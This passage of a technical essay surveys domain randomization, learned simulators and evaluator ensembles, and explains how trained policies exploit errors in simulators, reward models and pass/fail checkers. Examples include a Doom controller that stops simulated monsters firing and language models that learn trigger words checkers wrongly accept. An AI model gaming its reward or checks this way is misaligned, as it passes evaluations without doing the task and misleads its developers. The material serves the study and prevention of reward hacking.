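Both of the earlier teams also used the simulator's hidden information to make training easier. Reinforcement learning often trains a second network, the value network, to predict future reward, which helps judge whether an action was good. The robot doesn't need this network after training, so the network can receive information that the policy never sees. In the pushing experiment, it received all the random parameters. This reduces the variance that randomization adds to the learning signal, while the policy still has to infer the parameters from experience.

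Such adaptation is desirable in a robot because the real world is one more set of conditions to adapt to. It could be harmful with an ensemble of evaluators, because a policy that could detect which member was scoring it could exploit that member's errors.

### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove limits on how much a policy trained this way can lose. Their simulator is a set of M versions of a task. All the versions have the same states, actions and rewards, but an action can have different consequences in each. One version is an exact description of the real world, and nobody knows which. Training draws a version uniformly at the start of each episode of H steps, and the theory assumes that it finds the policy with the best average return. That policy may use the whole history of the episode.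 Its loss is

Gap(π) = (best possible return in the real world) − (return of π in the real world)

The largest possible gap is H, so the guarantee is useful if the gap grows more slowly than H.

All the bounds require that the policy can recover from its mistakes. In every version, it must be possible to get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to H.

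If any two versions differ by at least δ in the likely results of some action, a policy can tell them apart by trying the right actions. With S possible states, the bound is

Gap = O(D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴)

which grows only with the cube of log H. If some versions are too similar to distinguish, the bound is

Gap = O(D √(M³ H log(MH)))

Apart from the logarithm, quadrupling the episode length then doubles the total loss and halves the loss per step. Chen and colleagues also construct sets of tasks in which any policy loses at least on the order of √(DMH), so no policy can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

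The proof compares the trained policy with a base policy that loses at most C in every version. If the versions are distinguishable, the base policy could take informative actions early, rule out versions until one remained, and then act optimally. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss can't exceed C. Its loss can't be negative in any version, so even if all its losses fell in one version, the loss there would be at most M × C. The factor M appears because a policy that maximizes average return can do badly in the one version that happens to be real if it does well in the others.

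Real simulators have continuous settings, so the number of versions is infinite. The theory then needs a smoothness condition. Training must have a positive probability ν of drawing settings within some distance ε of reality, and the policy's return must change gradually among those settings. The bound becomes

Gap = O(D √(dH log(HN)) / ν + Lε)

where L is how fast the return changes with distance, and d and N measure the complexity of the set of simulators. Because the bound divides by ν, widening the ranges makes the guarantee weaker once they already contain reality. If the smoothness condition fails, the gap can again grow in proportion to H.

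The strongest assumption is that the set contains the real world. Chen and colleagues say their results extend easily to versions with different rewards. For an ensemble of evaluators, the corresponding assumption would be that one member measures true quality exactly, or almost exactly in the continuous case. An error shared by every member would violate this assumption.

### Why a policy looks better than it is

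The objective averages over every setting in the distribution, but a training run sees only a finite number. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when an optimizer maximizes the average return over n sampled simulators, Ĵₙ(π). They define the simulation optimization bias as

b = average over samples of [max over π of Ĵₙ(π)] − max over π of J(π)

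The first term is the score that the best policy for the sample appears to achieve. The second is the highest score that any policy achieves over the full distribution. The bias is never negative, even if the sample is fair, because the optimizer selects the policy based on the simulators that were drawn.

Suppose two policies each score +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other and across simulators, so both are worth 0 over the full distribution. If we select the policy with the higher mean score, that score is 0.5 on average with one simulator, because at least one policy scores +1 three times out of four. The average falls to about 0.27 with four simulators and about 0.14 with 16, closer to the selected policy's true value of 0.

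A policy trained on an ensemble of five reward models will tend to score higher on those five than on a sixth built the same way, because the ensemble is a small sample. Jakobi drew fresh settings for every trial, so his controllers couldn't specialize in a small fixed set.

The bias isn't directly computable, so Muratore, Gienger and Peters estimate a related quantity. For a candidate policy π′, the optimality gap is how far it falls short of the best policy over the full distribution:

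G(π′) = max over π of J(π) − J(π′)

On n fresh simulators, the estimated gap is

Ĝₙ(π′) = max over π of Ĵₙ(π) − Ĵₙ(π′)

On average, Ĝₙ is larger than G by the bias b. Since neither G nor b can be negative, a small average Ĝₙ means that both are small.

Their algorithm uses this estimate to decide when to stop training:

1. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators.
2. It trains several reference policies, each starting from the candidate and using its own fresh set of simulators.
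3. It runs the candidate and each reference on the reference's simulators, with identical starting positions and noise, and measures the reference's lead.
4. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the average lead. If the bound is above a chosen threshold, it starts again with more simulators.

The reference policies have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If they still perform only slightly better than the candidate, the candidate probably doesn't depend much on the particular simulators it trained on.

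The team tested the method on a tilting plate that has to keep a ball at its centre and on a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on one fixed simulator solved both tasks in simulation but failed all their real trials with the cart and all but two with the plate. Policies trained with randomization transferred in most cases. Some of these came from an existing method without the new stopping rule, so the experiment is better evidence for randomization than for the rule.

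The estimate takes a lot of computation, because each round trains all the reference policies as well as the candidate. It also covers only new draws from the same distribution. All the policies did worse than expected on the real cart, and the team suspected wear in a plastic gear, which more simulated samples wouldn't have revealed because the simulator didn't model it.

### Ranges that are too wide

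*Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) shows why varying everything as much as possible can fail. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. With wide randomization ranges, many simulated versions of the task were impossible because the peg was too big for the hole or the rope was too short.

In another task, a simulated arm learned to open a cabinet drawer when the cabinet's sideways position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm. At 10 cm, it learned to reach the handle but not to open the drawer. The policy had become too cautious, doing only the part of the task that earned reward across most of the cabinet's positions.

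Uniform sampling can also cause problems, even within sensible ranges. Mehta and colleagues trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength varied between 8 and 20, where lower values made landing harder. Policies trained across the whole range did poorly with weak engines. Policies trained only between 8 and 11 did better over the full range, even though most of it was outside their training range. In a simulated pushing task, uniform randomization made policies lose skills they had learned earlier in training. In a reaching task with eight random parameters, separate training runs produced very different results.

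Active domain randomization keeps the same ranges of simulator settings but changes how often training samples each part of them. After every episode in a varied simulator, the policy also runs in a reference simulator with default settings. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish recordings of the two runs. The component that proposes settings earns more reward when the discriminator succeeds, so it favours settings in which the policy behaves differently than it does in the reference simulator. As the policy improves in those settings, the recordings become harder to distinguish and the component shifts to other settings.

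On two tasks with real robots, the team tested five policies per method, with 25 goals each, under several torque or friction conditions. Active sampling matched or beat uniform sampling on average, and its results varied less between trials. But it can worsen the effects of a badly chosen range. When the range for engine power started at 6, active sampling concentrated on engines too weak for any policy to land safely, and the resulting policies were useless. The skewed sampling did show the team which part of the range caused the problem.

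Active domain randomization and OpenAI's automatic domain randomization are both abbreviated ADR. OpenAI's method expands the ranges from which simulator settings are drawn, while active domain randomization chooses where to train within those ranges. Neither method measures the real robot to choose the simulator's settings.

### Correcting the ranges with real trials

Chebotar and colleagues start with a narrow distribution of simulator settings and use a few real trials to move it. They train a policy in simulation and run it three times on the real robot, recording the joint angles and the position of the peg or drawer handle. Next, they run the same policy in thousands of simulators with different settings and compare each simulated recording with the real ones. They then shift the distribution towards the settings that produced the closest matches, limiting the KL divergence between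 the old and new distributions, and train the policy again.

At first, the real peg missed the hole. After two rounds, or six real training runs, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 test trials. The largest changes were in the rope's properties and in how strongly the robot responded to commands. In the drawer task, the robot at first pressed too hard on the handle with one finger, which forced its gripper open. After one round, it opened the drawer in all 20 test trials.

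The real trials don't need a reward, only observations of what happened. The program calculates rewards in simulation, where every detail of the scene is available. This is convenient in robotics but helps less with an evaluator, because the missing information there is the true quality of a response.

Mehta and colleagues object that methods of this kind can overfit to the target robot and that this one needs carefully tuned variances and a comparison function designed for each task. Different settings can also match the same recording. In the peg task, the fitted joint stiffness and damping were correlated because an error in one could partly compensate for an error in the other. A few trials can therefore produce settings that reproduce the current policy's movements but are not the true ones, and the remaining error may appear when a later policy moves differently.

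## Randomizing simulators that are themselves learned

A learned simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of a real system to predict what happens after each action. A policy can then train on those predictions alone. The simulators described so far had settings that a designer could name, such as the friction of a table or the mass of a puck, but a world model usually has none. Like a reward model, it consists of weights with no individual meaning and is least reliable in situations its training data didn't cover.

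### A policy that stopped monsters from firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller this way for a task from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers, and a second, recurrent network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The controller had only 1,088 parameters and never played the real game during training.

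In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could move so that it disappeared. Neither trick works in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that such policies usually reach situations that differ from the recordings and that the simulator gets wrong. The controller also received the simulator's internal state as an input, like a player who can read the game engine's memory. A language model in training normally gets only a score from its reward model, so it has less information to exploit.

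### Raising the temperature

The simulator's output is random. For each of the 64 numbers it produces five bell curves with a weight on each, picks a curve according to the weights, and draws a value from it. Different curves can stand for different events, such as a monster firing or not firing. A parameter called the temperature, τ, controls how random both draws are. Ha and Schmidhuber took the rule from *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017), which used it to generate drawings:

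new weight of a curve ∝ (old weight)^(1/τ)

new variance = τ × old variance

At τ = 1 the network's learned predictions are unchanged. Suppose the curve for "fires" has a weight of 5% and the curve for "doesn't fire" has the other 95%. At τ = 0.1 the chance of firing drops below one in a trillion, and at τ = 1.15 it rises to about 7%.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 real games. The table gives means and standard deviations.

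| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

The dramatic result in the top row mostly reflects a broken simulator. At τ = 0.1 the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to learn. Raising τ from 0.1 to 1 restores randomness that the network had already learned from the recordings. Only the last two temperatures add randomness beyond that, so the evidence that extra noise helps is the rise from 868 to 1,092.

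Setting the temperature τ too high makes the simulated game too hard to learn from. Fireballs move unpredictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason, so skill has less effect on the score. The controller trained at τ = 1.30 did worse on average than the one trained at 1.15, though it played more safely and its results varied much less.

The standard deviations describe the spread between games, so the averages are more precise than they might appear. The average of 1,092, for example, has a standard error of about 56. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs, which could produce a better or worse controller at the same temperature. The score in the simulator fell with every increase in τ, so it couldn't be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test their controllers in the real game to find it, and a developer adding noise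 to an evaluator would likewise need some measurement of true quality to choose how much to add.

### Keeping dropout on

Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, object that raising a simulator's temperature still leaves only one simulator. They wanted many, as in domain randomization, without training many networks. So they used dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training and is normally turned off afterwards. They trained the simulator with a dropout rate of 5%, then kept dropout on at 10% while the controller trained inside it. Each choice of units to switch off, called a mask, gives a slightly different simulator, and they used a new mask at every time step.

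They tested this mainly on CarRacing, a driving game in which a random policy scores −53 and the expert that supplied most of the recorded driving scores 885. All the controllers below trained only in learned simulators and then drove 100 races in the actual game.

| Simulator used to train the controller | Score in the real game |
|---|---|
| Plain learned simulator | 388 ± 157 |
| Plain, with weak Gaussian noise (variance 0.01) | 442 ± 171 |
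| Plain, with strong Gaussian noise (variance 1) | 180 ± 132 |
| Trained with dropout, which is then turned off | −36 ± 20 |
| Trained with dropout, which stays on | 610 ± 267 |
| Average prediction of ten masks | −53 ± 32 |
| Two separate networks, one drawn per episode | 402 ± 142 |
| Two separate networks, one drawn per step | −77 ± 13 |

Both simulators came from the same training procedure, but the score was −36 with dropout turned off and 610 with it left on. Greater accuracy can't explain the improvement, because in a version of the game with slightly simplified rewards, training with dropout made the simulator's predictions worse on new recordings, and raising the dropout rate afterwards made them worse still. Wellmer and Kwok conclude that a controller can easily exploit one inaccurate simulator but has trouble exploiting many at once. More dropout stopped helping past a rate somewhere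 between 10% and 20%.

Weak Gaussian noise helped a little, and strong noise did harm. The Gaussian noise has the same size everywhere, whereas the effect of dropout depends on the situation.

The simulator also has to be trained with dropout. When Wellmer and Kwok switched off units in a network trained without it, the masks changed the task itself, and the controller scored −43 in the simplified racing game and 339 in Doom, against 625 and 933 for the full method. Jakobi relied on a designer to decide which features the variation must preserve. Here, training partly replaces the designer, because every masked network has to predict the recordings reasonably well. But the masked networks share their training data and most of their weights, so they probably share many errors too.

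Averaging ten masks gave a single average simulator, and the controller drove no better than random. Averaging rewards is different because expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the simulator's transition probabilities.

The gain was smaller in Doom, where controllers scored 933 ± 552 with dropout and 849 ± 499 without, over 1,000 games each. In a footnote, Wellmer and Kwok report that they couldn't reproduce Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature results. Their plain simulator's 849 is close to the earlier 868 at τ = 1, so they probably disagree about the gain from raising the temperature. The 1,092 is therefore weak evidence for randomization. The racing result is better evidence, though it also comes from a single controller per method.

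### Ensembles of learned simulators

The poor results in the table's two-network rows have a cause specific to recurrent networks. Each network carries an internal state from one step to the next, and separately trained networks encode that state differently. Switching between them at every step means that one network receives a state only the other can decode. Wellmer and Kwok also used no more than two networks, a very small ensemble, because of the computation required.

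Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, avoided this problem. Their networks predicted the joint angles and velocities of simulated robots, so any member could continue from where another had stopped. A standard physics simulator played the part of reality. The method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real system for 3,000 time steps, or 6,000 for a humanoid.
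2. Train every member on all the data so far. The members differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they receive the data.
3. Train the policy on the members' predictions, drawing one member at random for each time step.
4. After every five updates, estimate the policy's performance with each member separately. Once the share of members that show an improvement stays below 70%, go back to the first step.

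With a single network on the swimming task, predicted performance rose while real performance fell, much like the curve that Gao and colleagues later measured for reward models. Ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks did progressively better, with the largest gains on the harder robots. The full method matched algorithms that learn directly from the real system while using about a hundredth of the data. Part of that success comes from the new real data collected in every round, which also corrects the networks in the states the latest policy has visited.

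Kurutach and colleagues also compared ways of using five ensemble members. Choosing a random member at each step was the most robust method across tasks. Using the mean or median prediction didn't prevent exploitation, and on one task performance fell late in training. The policy could also exploit individual members when one member was kept for a whole episode.

### Drawing per step or per episode

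Wellmer and Kwok found the same ordering with dropout in Doom, where using new masks at every step gave a score of 933, against 786 for one mask per episode. In the simplified racing game the scores were 625 ± 289 and 601 ± 197, too close to separate. The Doom result does not fit well with Jakobi's advice, and the usual practice in hand-built simulators, to fix the settings at the start of each trial.

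Wellmer and Kwok's explanation is that the controller meets over a thousand times as many simulators. That can't be the whole story, because independent draws at every step add up to a single noisy simulator. If the K members share the same states, and P₁ to P_K are their probabilities of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, the policy experiences

P(s′ | s, a) = [P₁(s′ | s, a) + … + P_K(s′ | s, a)] / K

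So their objection to temperature also applies to their own method, but the two methods add noise in different places. Members that learned from the same recordings tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones, so choosing among them at random adds the most noise where the predictions are least reliable.

Drawing a new simulator at every step also interrupts tricks that need several steps. Suppose a trick works in one simulator out of five and takes three steps. If the simulator stays fixed for the episode, the trick succeeds one time in five, which may be often enough to make it worthwhile. With a new draw at every step, it succeeds one time in 125. Randomizing reward models usually lacks this advantage, because a reward model usually scores a finished response once.

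One advantage of drawing once per episode is that the policy can learn to adapt. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, keep one member for each simulated run and give the policy a memory. They don't penalize uncertain predictions, but they end a run when the members disagree too much. Across 33 datasets, the method was competitive with leading methods that build in caution, and it set new records on seven. Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, apply simple random transformations to the learned simulator, which serve as something like physical settings. They tell the policy which transformation is in force during training, and afterward the system estimates the closest match from experience.

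### A proof that some exploitation is unavoidable

None of these methods removes every error that a policy could exploit, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this is almost impossible. The paper calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

J(π) > J(π′) in reality, but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) in the simulator

where J and Ĵ are the expected returns. The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions. It leaves out simulators that rank all policies exactly as reality does, and cases where every policy gets the same return. Any other simulator is exploitable if the set of possible policies is large enough to contain some policy along with all sufficiently small adjustments to its action probabilities. Restricting training to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets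 are large enough too.

If a small change to a policy raises its return in the simulator but lowers it in reality, the simulator ranks the old and new policies wrongly. If no such change exists within some small region of policies, the two returns always rise and fall together there. Returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so returns that rise and fall together in one region must do so everywhere. The simulator would therefore have to rank every policy correctly.

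An earlier theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues, which proves the same for imperfect reward functions, follows as a special case. The result also covers the noisy simulator produced by drawing a member at every step. Randomization can shrink the wrongly ranked gaps or make them harder for training to find, but it can't be expected to eliminate them.

A wrongly ranked pair may of course differ by a trivial amount. The paper therefore defines a relaxed version, in which a simulator is ε-exploitable only if both gaps are larger than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the simulator's transition probabilities for any state and action, measured by total variation distance. Let γ be the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much, so that 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the policy plans. The simulator is safe from ε-exploitation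 whenever that horizon is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1, the value of one perfect step, a simulator error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps. Reaching 101 steps, about nine times as many, requires reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%. No formula based only on ε and δ can guarantee a longer horizon.

The guarantee is hard to use with a learned simulator, because δ is the largest error in any situation, including those the recordings never covered. If the error in those uncovered situations is close to its maximum of 1, the safe horizon shrinks to about 1 + ε steps.

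### Limiting or repairing the simulator

The formula supports a precaution that was already common. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) combined an ensemble with a limit on the length of simulated runs, based on an estimate of how well the simulator generalizes. Exploitation of the simulator is still a problem in recent work on robots that learn from video. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, names it as the failure mode of training policies this way and recommends allowing updates only where the simulator has enough support. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to stretches where the simulator's predictions have become badly unrealistic.

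In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) repaired the simulator instead. They trained a policy for a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, using a simulator that was itself a network of 1.4 billion parameters that predicted camera images. One early policy moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the simulated box teleported into its grasp. Another kept the hand at a distance, and the box slid towards it on its own.

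The team ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and trained the simulator on the new data. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. The retrained simulator no longer allowed either trick, and the final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

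## Random draws, averages and the learner's attitude to risk

For learned simulators, drawing a random ensemble member at each step worked better than averaging the members' predictions. This advantage disappears with evaluators, because a policy that maximizes its expected score has the same optimum whether each response is scored by one randomly drawn member or receives the mean of all the members' scores.

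### Why draws and averages share an optimum

Suppose K members give a response y the scores r₁(y) to r_K(y), and training draws one member k for each response. The policy π then has the expected score

average over k of [average over y of r_k(y)] = average over y of [average over k of r_k(y)]

where y comes from π. The order of averaging makes no difference, and the right-hand side is the policy's score under the members' mean. A KL penalty doesn't depend on the draw, so adding one leaves the two objectives equal.

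The same holds for tasks with many steps. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The behaviour usually fits many reward functions, so they asked which policy is best given a probability distribution over the candidates. For a fixed policy in a system with finitely many states, the expected return from each state is

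V = (I − γT)⁻¹R

Here R lists the reward in each state, T holds the transition probabilities under the policy, γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. V is linear in R, so averaging V over the candidates gives the same result as calculating V for the average R. The best policy for an uncertain reward is therefore the best policy for its mean.

Training across varied evaluators is equivalent to training on their average, but this isn't true of simulators, because the transition probabilities appear inside the matrix inverse in the formula for expected return. Suppose a robot earns one point per step until it falls, with γ = 0.9. In one simulator it never falls, and its return is 10. In another it always falls after the first step, and its return is 1. Drawing one of the two at random for each episode gives an average return of 5.5. In the average simulator, the robot has a 50%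 chance of falling after each step, and its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8.

Image-classifier defences that randomly altered each input had a similar problem, because attackers searched for images that fooled the classifier on average over the alterations.

### Three evaluators and an exploit

In a simple example, three evaluators score responses from 0 to 1. An honest answer gets 0.7 from each. One exploit gets 1 from two of them but only 0.3 from the third, and another gets 1 from all three.

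| Response | Members' scores | Random draw (expected) or mean | Lowest score | Mean minus 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Exploit of two members | 1, 1, 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Exploit of all three | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random draws and averaging both favour the exploit that two members accept over the honest answer. Worst-case scoring rejects it, and so does an uncertainty penalty of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. No rule in the table rejects the exploit that all the members accept, because their scores contain no sign that anything is wrong.

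Averaging still helps when the policy can't move far from its starting point. The first member alone scores the two-member exploit 0.3 above the honest answer, while the ensemble scores it only 0.07 above. Suppose the starting model writes the exploit 1% of the time and the honest answer otherwise, and training uses a KL penalty with λ = 0.05. The optimal policy then writes the exploit 80% of the time when the first member is the only evaluator, but less than 4% of the time with the ensemble. If λ is small enough, the optimal policy writes the exploit most of the time even with the ensemble.

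A random draw has the same optimum as the mean but adds variance. The exploit's score has a standard deviation of 0.33 from one draw to the next, so the policy must average about 25 exploited responses to bring the standard error down to the size of the exploit's lead. A policy will probably take longer to adopt the exploit than it would with the mean, but it will also be slower to pick up real improvements that the members score differently. Drawing is attractive in practice because it needs one evaluation per response instead of three.

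### Random errors in pass/fail scores

The same algebra describes a test that sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and suppose each verdict flips with probability p. The expected score is

(1 − p)r + p(1 − r) = (1 − 2p)r + p

If p is below 0.5, the multiplier 1 − 2p is positive, so the more accurate of two policies has the higher expected score. With p = 0.2, for example, policies that are right 50% and 60% of the time have expected scores of 0.50 and 0.56. The noise shrinks the gap from 0.10 to 0.06 but doesn't change the order. At p = 0.5 all policies have the same expected score, and above 0.5 wrong answers score higher on average than right ones.

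Real checkers often make one kind of error more often than the other. If a checker accepts a fraction a of incorrect answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, the expected score is a + (1 − a − b)r. Statisticians call the multiplier 1 − a − b Youden's index.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what this does to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm for language models. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In their idealized model, the sign of Youden's index determines whether training makes the language model better or worse. Any positive index leads to the same final accuracy, but with an index of 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps as with error-free verdicts. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter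 model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the verdicts. Accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

Reaching the final accuracy may take a very long time, though. The model predicts that the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false rejections and 1/t with them, where t is the number of training steps. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth therefore takes about three times as many steps without false rejections and ten times as many with them. The policy also has to produce a correct answer now and then, because training can't reinforce a response that the policy never samples.

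Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and their effects on training. The table includes results they report from Rad and colleagues and from Ang Lv and colleagues, along with an experiment in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Experiment | Artificial errors | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy with errors |
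|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, average of six benchmarks | 10% of correct answers rejected | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Same | 10% of incorrect answers accepted | 48.4% | 46.8% |
| Lv and colleagues, mathematics | Verdicts flipped on 40% of questions | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Rad and colleagues, programming | Index of 0.3, mostly false rejections | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| Same | Index of 0.3, mostly false acceptances | 20.8% | 14.6% |

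Policies tolerate a surprising amount of random error. False acceptances do more damage than false rejections, although the formula weights them equally. One likely reason is that most answers to a hard question are wrong. If 5% of the answers are correct and the checker accepts 10% of the rest, about two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong.

Other results fit the theory less well. Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although the theory predicts that this would only slow learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation makes up for noise, using two small models and school mathematics problems. The gap in accuracy persisted even when training sampled many more responses per question.

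When training includes a KL penalty, noise can also lower the final result by acting like a stronger penalty. The optimal policy becomes proportional to π₀(y) × exp((1 − 2p)r(y)/λ). With p = 0.3, a penalty of λ = 0.1 has the same effect as one of 0.25 without noise, and longer training doesn't remove the difference. A developer who knew p could undo this by lowering λ or rescaling the scores. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the error rates from a small calibration set and corrects for them. On a set of programming problems, with a reward model supplying the verdicts, this raised one small model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

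These analyses assume that errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that four earlier noise models make this assumption, and tests it on 24,998 groups of eight real responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, though they note that the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

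### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random checker errors with errors that depend on the response. They trained policies to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, the policies improved from about 20% of answers right to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy.

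The team then made the checker accept any response that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the policy learned to open with the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy levelled off early because nearly every response now passed. With "python", the policy wrote Python-like code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a perfect checker.

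Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse the responses containing the trigger are than their group, on average, according to a perfect checker. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear. The imperfect checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly, because a trigger that was rare at the start could still spread to every response.

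The errors from randomly drawing an ensemble member are of this second type, even though the draw looks like random noise. Each member always scores a given response the same way, so the policy can still learn to use a trigger that raises the score from only some of the members.

Lowering the expected reward for an exploit can be enough to keep a policy from using it. According to Gupta and Joshi, one pattern in these experiments triggered a false positive only half the time, and the policy didn't exploit it. This resembles picking at random between two judges, only one of which has a loophole. But this is one pattern on one arithmetic task, and averaging the two judges would also have halved the expected reward.

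### Why averaging worked for Jakobi

Jakobi's algorithm could select controllers by their average score and still favour reliable ones because the scores had a ceiling. A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose no trial can score more than 1 and a controller averages at least 1 − e over m trials. Its total is at least m − me. The other m − 1 trials contribute at most m − 1, so

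score in any single trial ≥ 1 − me

In the triangle task, Jakobi scored each of the eight trials as 100 minus the robot's final distance from the triangle in centimetres. A controller whose average is close to the maximum must therefore do well even in its worst trial. For example, if its average is within 2 points of the maximum, every trial must be within 16 points of it.

The bound is weaker when the mean is further below the ceiling. In the three-evaluator example, the exploit's mean of 0.77 is 0.23 below the ceiling, so the bound only guarantees that every member gives it at least 0.3, which is the third member's score. If an honest answer could score 0.95 from every member, an exploit would need a mean above 0.95 to beat it, and then no member could score it below 0.85.

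So it matters whether honest work can earn the maximum score. A correct program can pass every test in a well-made suite, and a correct final answer can satisfy every accurate checker. But a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula has no maximum score, so a high enough score from one member of an ensemble can always outweigh a low score from another.

False rejections lower the average reward for honest work. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. If checkers accept 50% of correct answers, a trick that fools two checkers out of three gets a higher average reward than a correct answer. Difficult problems have the same effect. A policy that solves a problem one time in five gets an average reward of 0.2 from honest attempts, even with perfect checkers, so a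 partial exploit can get more early in training and lose that advantage as the policy improves.

A developer can also cap each member's score. A cap of 0.7 leaves the honest answer's score at 0.7 and cuts the exploit's scores to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.57. The developer has to apply the cap before averaging, because capping the exploit's mean of 0.77 would only bring it level with the honest answer. The cap removes any reason to write an answer that would score above 0.7, and setting it requires some idea of how high an honest answer should score.

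### Making the learner averse to risk

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, ran into the equivalence between draws and means while trying to make a robot cautious about its own reward function. Designers write reward functions with particular situations in mind, and the functions can be badly wrong elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written function as evidence about the true one. If w is the true reward function and w̃ is the one the designer wrote, they assume

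P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × average reward under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

where β expresses how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over w.

They tested this on a simulated robot crossing a grid of squares. The training map contained only dirt and grass besides the target, while 5% of the test map was lava. A reward function that penalizes lava produces the same behaviour on the training map as one that ignores it, so the robot can't tell from the written function which of the two the designer wanted. It ends up with many candidate reward functions that assign different rewards to lava.

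Maximizing the average over the candidates would ignore that disagreement, because it is equivalent to planning with their mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled a set of candidates and chose the route with the best worst-case score. The robot mostly avoided the lava without being told to. In another version, two sensors had always agreed during training, but some test squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that followed the written function went to those squares, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

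The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the reward function was applied. The method also can't help unless some candidate is reasonably close to the true reward. If every candidate gives lava a high reward, even the worst-case score is high, as with the exploit that scored 1, 1 and 1.

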